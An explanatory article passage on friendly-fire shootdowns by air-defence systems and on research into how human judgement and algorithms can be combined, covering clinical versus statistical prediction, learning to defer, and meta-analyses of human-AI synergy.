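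According to the British inquiry, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the battery's crew had been facing a real missile, waiting could have killed them. But the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had held fire. The firing doctrine did not take into account that a short delay could provide very useful information.

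DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the rules. The British board found that the rules themselves did not give friendly aircraft enough protection. Both findings can be right, because the crew applied a procedure designed for airspace with more missiles and fewer friendly aircraft.

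The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, whose poor performance in exercises was already well known, and improving the exchange of data between air-defence units. It also wanted operators to have more control over a largely automatic system, with new software, displays and training to support them. More control would help only if the crew had evidence the computer lacked or time to check its output. The experiments on over-reliance give little reason to expect that a person with neither would stop a wrong engagement, and on the Vincennes the crew introduced the errors.

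### The Gettysburg in 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the destroyed jet survived. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew had mistaken the jet for a missile, as happened with the Patriots, in this case an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind that Yemen's Houthi movement had been firing at the American ships.

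A year later the Navy released its investigation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistaken judgement firmly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds a history of equipment failures. The Navy's summary does not include the radar track or any identification replies, so it is more useful for explaining how the crew worked together than for estimating how strong their evidence was.

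### What accident inquiries leave out

Investigators study these cases because of how they ended. Suppose crews expect an attack in 900 of 1,000 tense encounters, and misidentify an aircraft in 1% of encounters whether they expect an attack or not. Investigators would then examine ten accidents and find that the crew had expected an attack in nine of them, although the expectation had no effect. To find out whether expecting an attack matters, they would also have to examine the 990 correct identifications.

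Petrov's case has the opposite bias. People remember it because he overruled a warning and was right. It does not show how often officers who distrust their instruments are right, and an officer who dismissed a real attack might not have survived to describe it.

An inquiry that looks only at missed threats will tend to favour a lower threshold for firing, which makes false alarms more likely, and one that looks only at false alarms will tend to do the opposite. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the factors in Rogers's decision to fire at Flight 655 fourteen months after the attack.

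Navies could gather some of the missing evidence by comparing routine recordings with crews' reports from encounters that ended peacefully, such as most of the 150 challenges before the Vincennes shooting. They could then measure how often people misread an altitude or assign a code to the wrong aircraft in such encounters.

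## Ways to combine a person's judgement with an algorithm's

Records of ordinary encounters would also help a navy decide how to divide the work between its operators and computers. A formula can combine the operator's estimate with the computer's, a rule can assign each contact to one or the other, or the operator can combine the estimates with better support than a number alone.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

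In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of turning facts into a forecast. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In statistical prediction, the forecast comes from an equation, a table or a simple count. Grove and Meehl report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that about 20 studies had compared the two by 1954. The statistical method did at least as well in every one, once they had corrected a study that Meehl had scored in the clinicians' favour.

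The formulas were often crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted the behaviour of 3,000 Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

Grove and Meehl also summarise a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the person was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. In the full version, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. In most of the studies, people had more information than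 the formula, and their training and experience made little difference.

However, the meta-analysis left out studies in which the person and the algorithm each had information the other lacked. Air-surveillance operators often have information the computer lacks, so the score of 64 to 8 does not show that a computer should ignore their judgement.

People also seem to be better at observing facts than at combining them. In 1941, Wittman studied electroshock therapy for schizophrenia using a scale that added up 30 ratings of each patient. Many of the ratings were psychiatric judgements, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Across 343 patients, the scale correctly predicted which of five outcomes would occur about 81% of the time, while the psychiatric staff were right about 45% of the time. Grove and Meehl therefore see nothing wrong with using a skilled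 clinician's rating as an input to a formula.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. But Meehl argued that clinicians rarely know anything so clear and decisive.

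Suppose a formula is right in 90% of ordinary cases. In 10 cases out of 1,000, a person knows a decisive fact that makes the formula wrong, and overruling it gains 10 correct answers. But the same person also overrules it in 50 ordinary cases because of facts that only seem decisive. This spoils 45 correct answers and corrects 5 wrong ones, a net loss of 40. Overruling improves the overall results only if the person makes no more than about 12 mistaken interventions for every 10 justified ones. An organisation that allows people to overrule a formula should therefore log each occasion with the reason, and check later who was right.

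For the unidentified aircraft, the decisive fact could be a report that a damaged friendly aircraft is coming home on this route. It is evidence like any other, so the operator can give it a likelihood ratio. Say that such a report precedes 30% of the non-hostile contacts that show all three signals, but by coincidence only 1% of the hostile ones. The odds behind the 61% estimate then fall by a factor of 30:

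1.55 / 30 ≈ 0.05

This is a probability of about 5%. If the console has a field for such reports, the computer can do this calculation, and the operator doesn't need to overrule anything.

### The person as one more sensor

Most of what an operator knows is less clear-cut than a broken leg. A computer can still use it by treating the operator as another source with a measurable error rate:

1. The operator states a probability before seeing the algorithm's.
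2. The computer stores both estimates and, when someone finds out, what the aircraft was.
3. An analyst fits a logistic regression to the stored cases.

With L_H for the log-odds of the person's estimate and L_A for those of the algorithm's, the regression finds the constants that best predict the outcomes:

combined log-odds = c + w_H × L_H + w_A × L_A

Both weights are 1 and c is 3.89 if the two sources are calibrated, start from the 2% base rate and have conditionally independent evidence. These values give the earlier rule for combining two stations' reports. Overconfidence and shared evidence lower the weights, so the fit allows for both, as the supra-Bayesian method does. If the operator has already seen the algorithm's estimate, the operator's own estimate partly repeats it, and the weights no longer describe two separate sources.

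Even if a person gives only a label, it can be treated as a sensor reading. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) multiply a model's calibrated probabilities by the person's confusion matrix. Suppose the model gives "fighter" 60% and "airliner" 40%, and the operator says "airliner". If this operator says "airliner" for 90% of airliners and 20% of fighters, the products are 0.36 for "airliner" and 0.12 for "fighter", which makes "airliner" 75% likely.

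The regression has been useful even when the person is less accurate than the algorithm. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) applied it to forecasts of the results of neuroscience studies. Language models forecast more accurately than the human participants, but adding the participants' confidence-weighted answers made the forecasts more accurate still. According to the paper, such a gain requires that people be more accurate when they are more confident and that they make different mistakes from the machine.

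Someone might hope to skip the data collection and use a sensible fixed rule, such as following whichever source is more confident. The following invented record of 375 contacts shows the danger:

| Person says | Algorithm says | Hostile | Not hostile | More confident source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 180 | 0 | Hostile |
| 90% | 20% | 0 | 20 | Hostile |
| 40% | 80% | 0 | 45 | Hostile |
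| 40% | 20% | 30 | 0 | Not hostile |
| 0% | 20% | 0 | 100 | Not hostile |

The person and the algorithm are both perfectly calibrated. For instance, of the 200 contacts that the person rates 90% likely to be hostile, 180 are hostile. If any probability above 50% counts as "hostile", the person alone classifies 87% of the contacts correctly and the algorithm alone 80%. Following whichever source is more confident classifies only 75% correctly, which is worse than using either alone.

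*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that this problem is general: any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate source, unless it in effect always follows the same source. The theorem allows for a second source that only corrects obvious errors, as in the broken leg example, but it is not enough for that source to be very confident. The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee in every possible situation. An analyst with records of both sources on the same cases can do better, because the records show how the sources' errors are correlated.

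### Where the formula fails

A regression gives the person's estimate the same weight in every case, including the rare one in which the person knows something decisive. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for the operator and 0.9 for the algorithm, which makes c 0.78. The algorithm says 61%. The operator knows about the damaged aircraft and correctly says 5%. The result is

0.78 + 0.3 × (−2.94) + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.29

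or 57%. The formula has all but ignored the one person who knew the answer. Decisive facts need their own input, separate from the operator's general impression.

An operator who knows how the formula works can also slant the result. With the algorithm at 61%, an honest estimate of 10% gives a combined 63%. If the operator is afraid of missing an attack and says 50% instead, the result is 76%. Refitting the weights would correct for exaggeration if every operator exaggerated to the same degree, but otherwise it would also discount honest operators' estimates. Rewarding operators with a proper scoring rule removes some of the temptation, but not all of it for someone who thinks the ship is in danger.

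The method also needs cases with known outcomes, and few of the recorded aircraft will be hostile. A navy would so have to pool data from its operators and give them all the same weight, although some deserve more weight than others.

### How accuracy and shared errors determine the gain

With enough data, an analyst can work out beforehand whether the combination is worth the trouble. Recall that d′ measures how well a source tells two groups apart. If the person and the algorithm have sensitivities d_H and d_A, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best combination has a sensitivity d given by

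d² = (d_H² + d_A² − 2ρ × d_H × d_A) / (1 − ρ²)

This assumes bell-shaped errors. For two equally probable hypotheses, it gives these accuracies:

| Correlation of errors | Both 80% accurate alone | Person 70%, algorithm 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 80% |

A person who is less accurate than the algorithm adds almost nothing when their errors are correlated. In the right-hand column, the gain falls to zero at a correlation of 0.62. Above that, the best weight on the person's estimate is negative, because a high estimate from the person is then mainly a sign that the algorithm's estimate is also too high. Designers should not rely on this effect, since a small error in the estimated correlation would change the sign of the weight.

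In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) derived a formula of the same form for tasks with many possible answers and tested it on photographs. They took 1,200 pictures from 16 categories, such as bears, ovens and boats, and applied four levels of distortion to each. A group of 145 people named what they saw and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks, each in four versions with different amounts of training on distorted images, did the same task.

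Their model assumes that every classifier, human or machine, has a hidden score for each category. The correct category's score is higher on average, and two classifiers' scores for the same picture can be correlated. A network outputs all 16 scores as probabilities, but a person gives only a chosen category and a confidence rating, from which the model infers the person's scores.

The estimated correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. A mixed pair therefore often did better than two people or two networks, as long as the person and the network were about equally accurate. When their accuracies were too far apart, it was better to pair two classifiers of the more accurate kind.

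Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity as a person and an algorithm together beating both a pair of people and a pair of algorithms. A mixed pair can fail this test and still beat its better member. In the table above, an 80% algorithm and a 70% person with a correlation of 0.4 reach 81%, slightly better than the algorithm alone. But two 80% algorithms with a correlation of 0.7 would reach 82%. A buyer free to choose would therefore do better to add the second algorithm, though one who already employs the person may still gain from asking for their judgement.

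Asking people how sure they are improved accuracy, and it takes little effort compared with training a better network. On the most distorted pictures, pairs of a person and a network were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their chosen labels. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the network's scores instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, and with corrections for the categories that each classifier tended to confuse, accuracy reached 74.8%.

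Steyvers and colleagues also recommend making an algorithm's advice as independent as possible of human judgement. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, similarly suggests training the algorithm on information that the person isn't already using. For the air-surveillance operator, an algorithm that analysed only the radio emissions might be more useful than a more accurate one that also used the radar track.

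### Learning to defer

Combining two estimates requires the person to look at every case. If the algorithm is nearly always right about some kinds of case, it may be better to divide the work.

The simplest rule passes a case to a person when the algorithm's confidence is below some limit. But an uncertain algorithm is not a good enough reason to ask someone who would do no better. "Learning to defer", a term that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced in 2018, compares the two. The system passes on a case if

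P(person is right | case) > P(algorithm is right | case)

To learn which cases to pass to a person, the system needs past cases that include both the person's answer and the correct answer. During training, it is penalised for the algorithm's mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on. It can then learn, for example, to keep blurred radar images on which it is 70% accurate because operators are only 60% accurate, and to pass on camera images on which it is 90% accurate because operators are 97% accurate.

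Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a system of this kind on past breast-cancer screening data from the United Kingdom, where two readers normally check each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. In 2023 they reported that dividing the cases would have reduced clinicians' workload by 66% and cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. They calculated these figures from readings clinicians had already made and did not test the system in use.

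### Choosing what to automate and what to show

When an algorithm decides some cases and people decide the rest, the designer must choose which cases to automate and what to show people about the others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, use one curve, V(x), to answer both questions. V(x) is the share of cases people classify correctly when a calibrated algorithm shows them the probability x. The algorithm alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the cases where this probability exceeds V(x) and send the rest to people.

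The designer can also use the shape of the curve to decide how much to disclose. Suppose half the cases have an x of 40% and half have 60%. The designer can display each figure, or tell people only that the average is 50%. Displaying each figure gives an accuracy halfway between V(40%) and V(60%), and hiding them gives V(50%). If the curve is bowl-shaped, disclosure is always at least as good. If it bulges upwards somewhere, perhaps because people stop making an effort when the algorithm's estimate seems certain, hiding part of the information can be better.

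The method does not require a theory of how people think. It works whether they neglect the algorithm, trust it too much or get lazy, because V measures only the result. It assumes that people respond to the displayed probability in the same way regardless of how that probability was produced.

In an experiment to estimate V, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia as true or false. They could search the internet and earned money for accuracy. For each statement, they also saw GPT-4o's recalibrated probability that it was true. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, had no internet access. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the model alone.

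Despite the near-tie, people's accuracy relative to the model's varied widely with the model's confidence. When the model gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, better than a coin toss. When it was confident, they did worse than if they had copied it. The curve therefore supported automating every statement to which the model gave less than 33% or more than 69%. Because the curve was also bowl-shaped, people should see the model's probability for the rest.

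Agarwal and colleagues then tried five policies on 2,000 new participants and compared the results with what the curve had predicted:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything, without the model | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see its probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
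| Automate confident cases, people judge the rest without the model | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Automate confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The method did well at predicting a policy's result before the policy was tried, which is a hard test. Showing people the model's probability helped a lot when they had to judge every statement, but hardly at all once the confident cases were removed. This agrees with the policy calculated in the radiology study, under which radiologists seldom saw the algorithm's prediction. Dividing the cases also saved time. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they judged everything with the model's help. Averaged over all the statements, their time fell to about 20 seconds under the last policy and 16 under the one before it.

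Agarwal and colleagues also tried the formula approach, fitting a classifier to the model's probabilities and the estimates that people gave after seeing them. It reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for the best division of cases. Collecting everyone's estimate and combining it with the model's would have gained almost nothing here, and would have given people a reason to slant their reports.

The largest prediction error was for people working without the model, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. This is probably because statements that are easy for the model are also somewhat easier for people, so the average statement is easier than one about which the model is uncertain. The usual way to plan a division of work is to look up how well people did unaided, and this produced larger errors. For the statements that the model rated least likely to be true, that method predicted that people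 would be right 61% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time when they saw the model's low probability.

A better algorithm leaves fewer cases for people to judge. In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access, which alone judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best division would send 13.9% of the statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people judged every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Wrong or ambiguous labels also limit the measured accuracy, and accounted for 12 of the 20 apparent errors by Sol that the researchers checked.

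Dividing the cases leaves nobody to notice a broken leg in the automated ones, a weakness that an average does not reveal. If the console gave a 98% probability that an aircraft was hostile and the rule automated everything above 95%, an operator who knew about the damaged friendly aircraft would have no say. The risk is smaller with Wikipedia statements, which rarely involve private knowledge and do little harm if mislabelled. For decisions such as whether to fire, the rule would also have to compare expected losses rather than accuracies.

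### Helping the person to combine

The law or the commander often requires a person to decide every case. The designer can then improve only what the person sees and when. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of an algorithm's advice into the information it adds to what the person already knows and the harm from using it badly. The radiologists' neglect of overlap is an example of that harm.

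The best way to help people use an algorithm depends on which mistake they make. The fact-checkers gave the model's evidence a weight of about 0.8, close to the correct 1, but gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Of the statements they declared certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight on the model would add only 0.1. The radiologists instead gave the algorithm too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs misjudge their own ability but trust outside advice, though this is still a guess based on one study of each group.

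**Judging before seeing the algorithm's answer.** Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the algorithm's reading agreed with the algorithm less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower.

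Committing to an answer seems to make people defend it. They then resist good advice as well as bad, so answering first suits people who copy the algorithm, not those who already neglect it. Participants in the face-judging experiment also answered first, and they usually kept their first estimate. Recording the first judgement is still worthwhile if a formula will use it, or if investigators may later need to know who introduced an error.

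**Being made to stop and think.** In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of showing an AI's suggestions to 199 people, whose task was to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it to appear, and some saw it only if they asked. These three designs were meant to interrupt the habit of accepting a suggestion at once. Taken together, they reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

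People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and these designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. An operator who dislikes a delay may bypass it. In air defence, the delay can also be harmful.

**Receiving a set of plausible answers.** An algorithm can show every answer it cannot reasonably exclude, instead of only its best guess. In conformal prediction, the usual method, an analyst checks how much probability the algorithm gave to the correct answer in past cases. Suppose it gave the correct type of aircraft at least 8% in nine cases out of ten. The display then lists every type with at least 8%. If a new contact gets 55% for fighter, 30% for airliner, 10% for transport and 5% for drone, the operator sees the first three.

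If new cases resemble the old ones, about 90% of such lists contain the right answer. The 90% is an average over all cases, and the share can be much lower for rare types of case. A longer list indicates that the algorithm's prediction is less certain.

In a 2024 randomised trial by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues, people were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. In another 2024 experiment, Dongping Zhang and colleagues compared the lists with showing only the algorithm's top answer or top few answers. The lists were no better on easy pictures, and sometimes worse. They helped most with pictures unlike those in the algorithm's training data, especially when the list was short.

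Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez ran an experiment with 2,751 people, using the distorted photographs from the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Some participants had to choose an answer from the algorithm's list, while others could also choose one outside it. Those who had to stay within the list did better, evidently because the others left it too often, just as clinicians see too many broken-leg exceptions. But people restricted to the list can't give the right answer when the algorithm has excluded it, which is a serious drawback if the operator has information of their own.

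**Receiving probabilities adjusted to one's own confidence.** A probability can be calibrated overall but too high for contacts the operator doubts are hostile and too low for those the operator suspects. Suppose the console gives 60% to 200 contacts, of which 120 are hostile. The operator doubts that 100 of them are hostile, and 30 of those are. The operator suspects the other 100, and 90 of those are hostile. An adjusted display would show 30% when the operator has expressed doubt and 90% when the operator has expressed suspicion.

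Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez proved in 2023 that ordinary calibration can leave even a rational person unable to find the best way to use an algorithm, and that an adjustment of this kind solves the problem. In a later experiment, 703 people played a card game with an AI's help. They did better the more closely the AI's confidence was aligned with their own in this sense, and adjusting the AI's confidence improved their results.

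The adjusted figure already includes the operator's opinion. An operator who saw 90% and then added their own suspicion would count that suspicion twice, so the display has to make clear that the figure is a conclusion, not new evidence. The arrangement is then close to one in which a formula decides and the operator can overrule it.

A designer could also exaggerate the algorithm's probabilities to make up for people who give them too little weight. Someone who halves the log-odds would treat a displayed 94% as 80%, so the system would display 94% when the algorithm's actual estimate was 80%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit may wear off once people learn that the numbers are inflated. On a warship, people who had learned this might also stop trusting numbers that weren't inflated.

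### Matching the arrangement to the situation

No experiment has compared all of these arrangements on one task, so the choice has to rest on where each is known to fail:

| Situation | Suitable arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very little time | Divide the cases beforehand, and automate only actions that can be undone | A Patriot crew with one minute could neither record an estimate nor think twice |
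| The person often knows something useful that the algorithm lacks | Record the person's estimate first, then combine by formula | People observe well but combine badly |
| The person occasionally knows something decisive | Give such facts their own input, or let the person overrule with a logged reason | An average weight would bury the fact, and automation would never ask for it |
| The person gains by misreporting | Divide the cases, or reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule | A formula that uses people's estimates invites them to slant the estimates |
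| One person must answer for the decision | Let the person decide, with their first estimate and the formula's result side by side | The person keeps control, and the record shows what they changed |

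## Measuring whether the combination beats its parts

To find out whether its chosen arrangement works, a navy has to test the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together. Researchers call the result augmentation if the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than either one alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows why all three arms are needed. The participants came from the same pool in both of these tasks, and the algorithm was equally accurate:

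| Task | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the hotel task had no algorithm-alone arm, the combination would look like a success because it is 14 percentage points better than people alone. But a website that already had the algorithm would make 40 more mistakes in every 1,000 reviews if it added people, and it would also have to pay them. In the bird task, leaving out the person-alone arm would exaggerate the benefit, since the pair is 17 points better than the algorithm but only 9 points better than people alone.

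Augmentation is still the right measure when the law or a commander requires a person to decide, because using the algorithm alone is not an option. But this measure cannot show whether requiring a person to decide improves decisions.

Comparing the pair with the better of its parts is slightly unfair to the pair if researchers use the same results to pick the better part. Suppose the person and the algorithm are both right 80% of the time, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The higher of the two measurements will average 81.1%, so a pair that is also right 80% of the time will seem to do worse. Researchers can avoid this by picking the better part on one set of cases and comparing it with the pair on another.

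### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported all three arms. They found 106, which gave 370 separate comparisons, or effect sizes:

| Pair compared with | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

On average, then, the experiments found augmentation without synergy.

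Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. It lets researchers combine experiments that measured accuracy, error or quality on different scales. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same loss would have a g of −0.46, so a g further from zero does not always mean a larger practical loss.

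The results varied enormously, and chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Two features of the experiments explain part of the rest:

| | g against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Algorithm stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

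In a decision task, such as classifying aircraft, people choose from a fixed set of options. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text. Only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, so their positive average could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are more accurate than an algorithm are also better at judging when to trust it. This may be true, but even if it weren't, the combination would more easily beat both its parts when the people are more accurate than the algorithm. Suppose advice always raises people's accuracy by 5 points. People who are right 80% of the time would reach 85%, beating both their unaided accuracy and an algorithm that is right 70% of the time. People who are right 60% of the time would reach only 65%, far below an algorithm that is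 right 80% of the time.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the algorithm's output, so the average of −0.23 mostly reflects that arrangement. Only three experiments divided the work between person and algorithm in advance. Their average was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work is better.

In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an earlier version of the analysis argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved to catch rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture. For example, suppose an algorithm misclassifies 20 of 1,000 aircraft, including two airliners that the ship would then fire on. An operator working with it misclassifies 30 aircraft but no airliners. The pair is less accurate, but if firing on an airliner counts as a loss of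 100 and any other error as a loss of 1, the algorithm alone has a total loss of 218 and the pair has a total loss of 30.

Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that account for how serious each kind of error is. However, researchers still have to show that people catch the rare errors, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they do. Such a test has to be large, because if an error occurs once in 1,000 cases, it takes about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

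The experiments are also old by AI standards, and few used generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The other 91% cannot show whether using the AI alone would have been better.

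AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures are less certain than the intervals suggest. Still, almost none of these studies were in the first meta-analysis, and together they also show a loss. The two intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown.

### Feedback and explanations

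In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examine the experiments in all 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. They argue that most of the experiments gave people no real chance to learn how to use the algorithm. Participants typically came for one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without outcome feedback, which means being told the correct answer after responding. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback.

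Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without feedback. The figures are g against the better of the two, with 95% intervals:

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 2.4 |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 21 |

The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio in favour of models in which feedback makes a difference. When the AI gave no explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which is weak evidence that feedback made no difference.

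This result suggests why the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but someone who sees the outcomes can learn which explanations to believe.

However, none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may also differ in other ways. Suppose feedback has no effect and synergy depends only on who is stronger alone, averaging 0.46 when people are stronger and −0.54 when they are not, as in the meta-analysis. If people were stronger in 60% of the comparisons with feedback and 30% of those without, average synergy would be 0.06 with feedback and −0.24 without. This gap of 0.30 is about the size of the one in the first row of the table.

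Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by adding each feature from the 2024 meta-analysis to their model in turn. The direction of the results stayed the same, so it is less likely that any one of those features explains the whole pattern. Several could still explain it together, or a feature that nobody recorded could. For instance, researchers may give feedback mainly in tasks they expect people to learn.

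The strongest result, for feedback combined with explanations, has the least evidence behind it. It rests on only 24 effect sizes, which come from just four studies according to Berger and colleagues' own list. In one of these, a 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues deliberately used an AI about as accurate as the participants, which makes synergy easier to achieve. The human-AI pairs achieved synergy, but explanations did not increase it.

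Random assignment gives better evidence about what feedback does. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 420 students answer reasoning questions and then reconsider five of them with a language model's advice. For the first four, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. Half the conditions included feedback. On the fifth question, the model always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. In the conditions where students could chat with the model, this is how many gave up their correct answer:

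| | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Feedback affects whom people trust. Students learned to distinguish a good adviser from a bad one when they received feedback, but when they didn't, chance could explain the difference between the two groups.

The experiment does not show that feedback produces synergy. The students who had learned to trust a good adviser were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong. People tend to do the same with very reliable automated aids. The experiment measured reliance on advisers that were at first always right or always wrong, whereas a real algorithm is usually right and sometimes wrong. A test of synergy would have to measure whether feedback helps people recognise which of the algorithm's answers to doubt.

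Jones and colleagues also provide some evidence about explanations. Other students saw only the model's answer, without any argument for it. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who could discuss the question with the model. A conversation contains more than an explanation, but the result shows that letting an AI argue for its answer can make its errors more harmful.

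### Whether people who know their own accuracy gain more

An operator who knows how often their own judgement is right should be better at deciding when to defer to the console. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for this pattern in public data from the radiology experiment. He measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy and calibration, defined as how close their average confidence came to that accuracy. He compared both with how much their accuracy improved when they saw the algorithm's predictions.

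Across 15 findings on the X-rays, the 227 radiologists agreed with the expert panel 90.1% of the time without the algorithm and 90.6% with it. The table shows how much more or less a radiologist gained, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of accuracy or calibration:

| | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Each considered alone | −0.34 | −0.01 |
| Both considered together | −0.69 | +0.49 |

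Among equally accurate radiologists, better calibration predicts a larger gain from adding an algorithm. Calibration alone does not predict the gain, because well-calibrated radiologists also tend to be more accurate (the figures imply a correlation of about 0.7), which leaves fewer mistakes for the algorithm to correct. The two effects cancel out unless the analysis controls for accuracy.

A gain of 0.49 points would remove about 5% of the radiologists' errors, which is useful but small. The evidence for it is also tentative. Martin did not preregister his analysis, and although the estimate stayed positive when he changed the sample or the measure of calibration, several of the resulting estimates could be due to chance. For example, the estimated gain was 0.36 points (p = 0.24) when he used expected calibration error. The analysis measures augmentation, because it compares the radiologists'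 aided work with their own unaided work.

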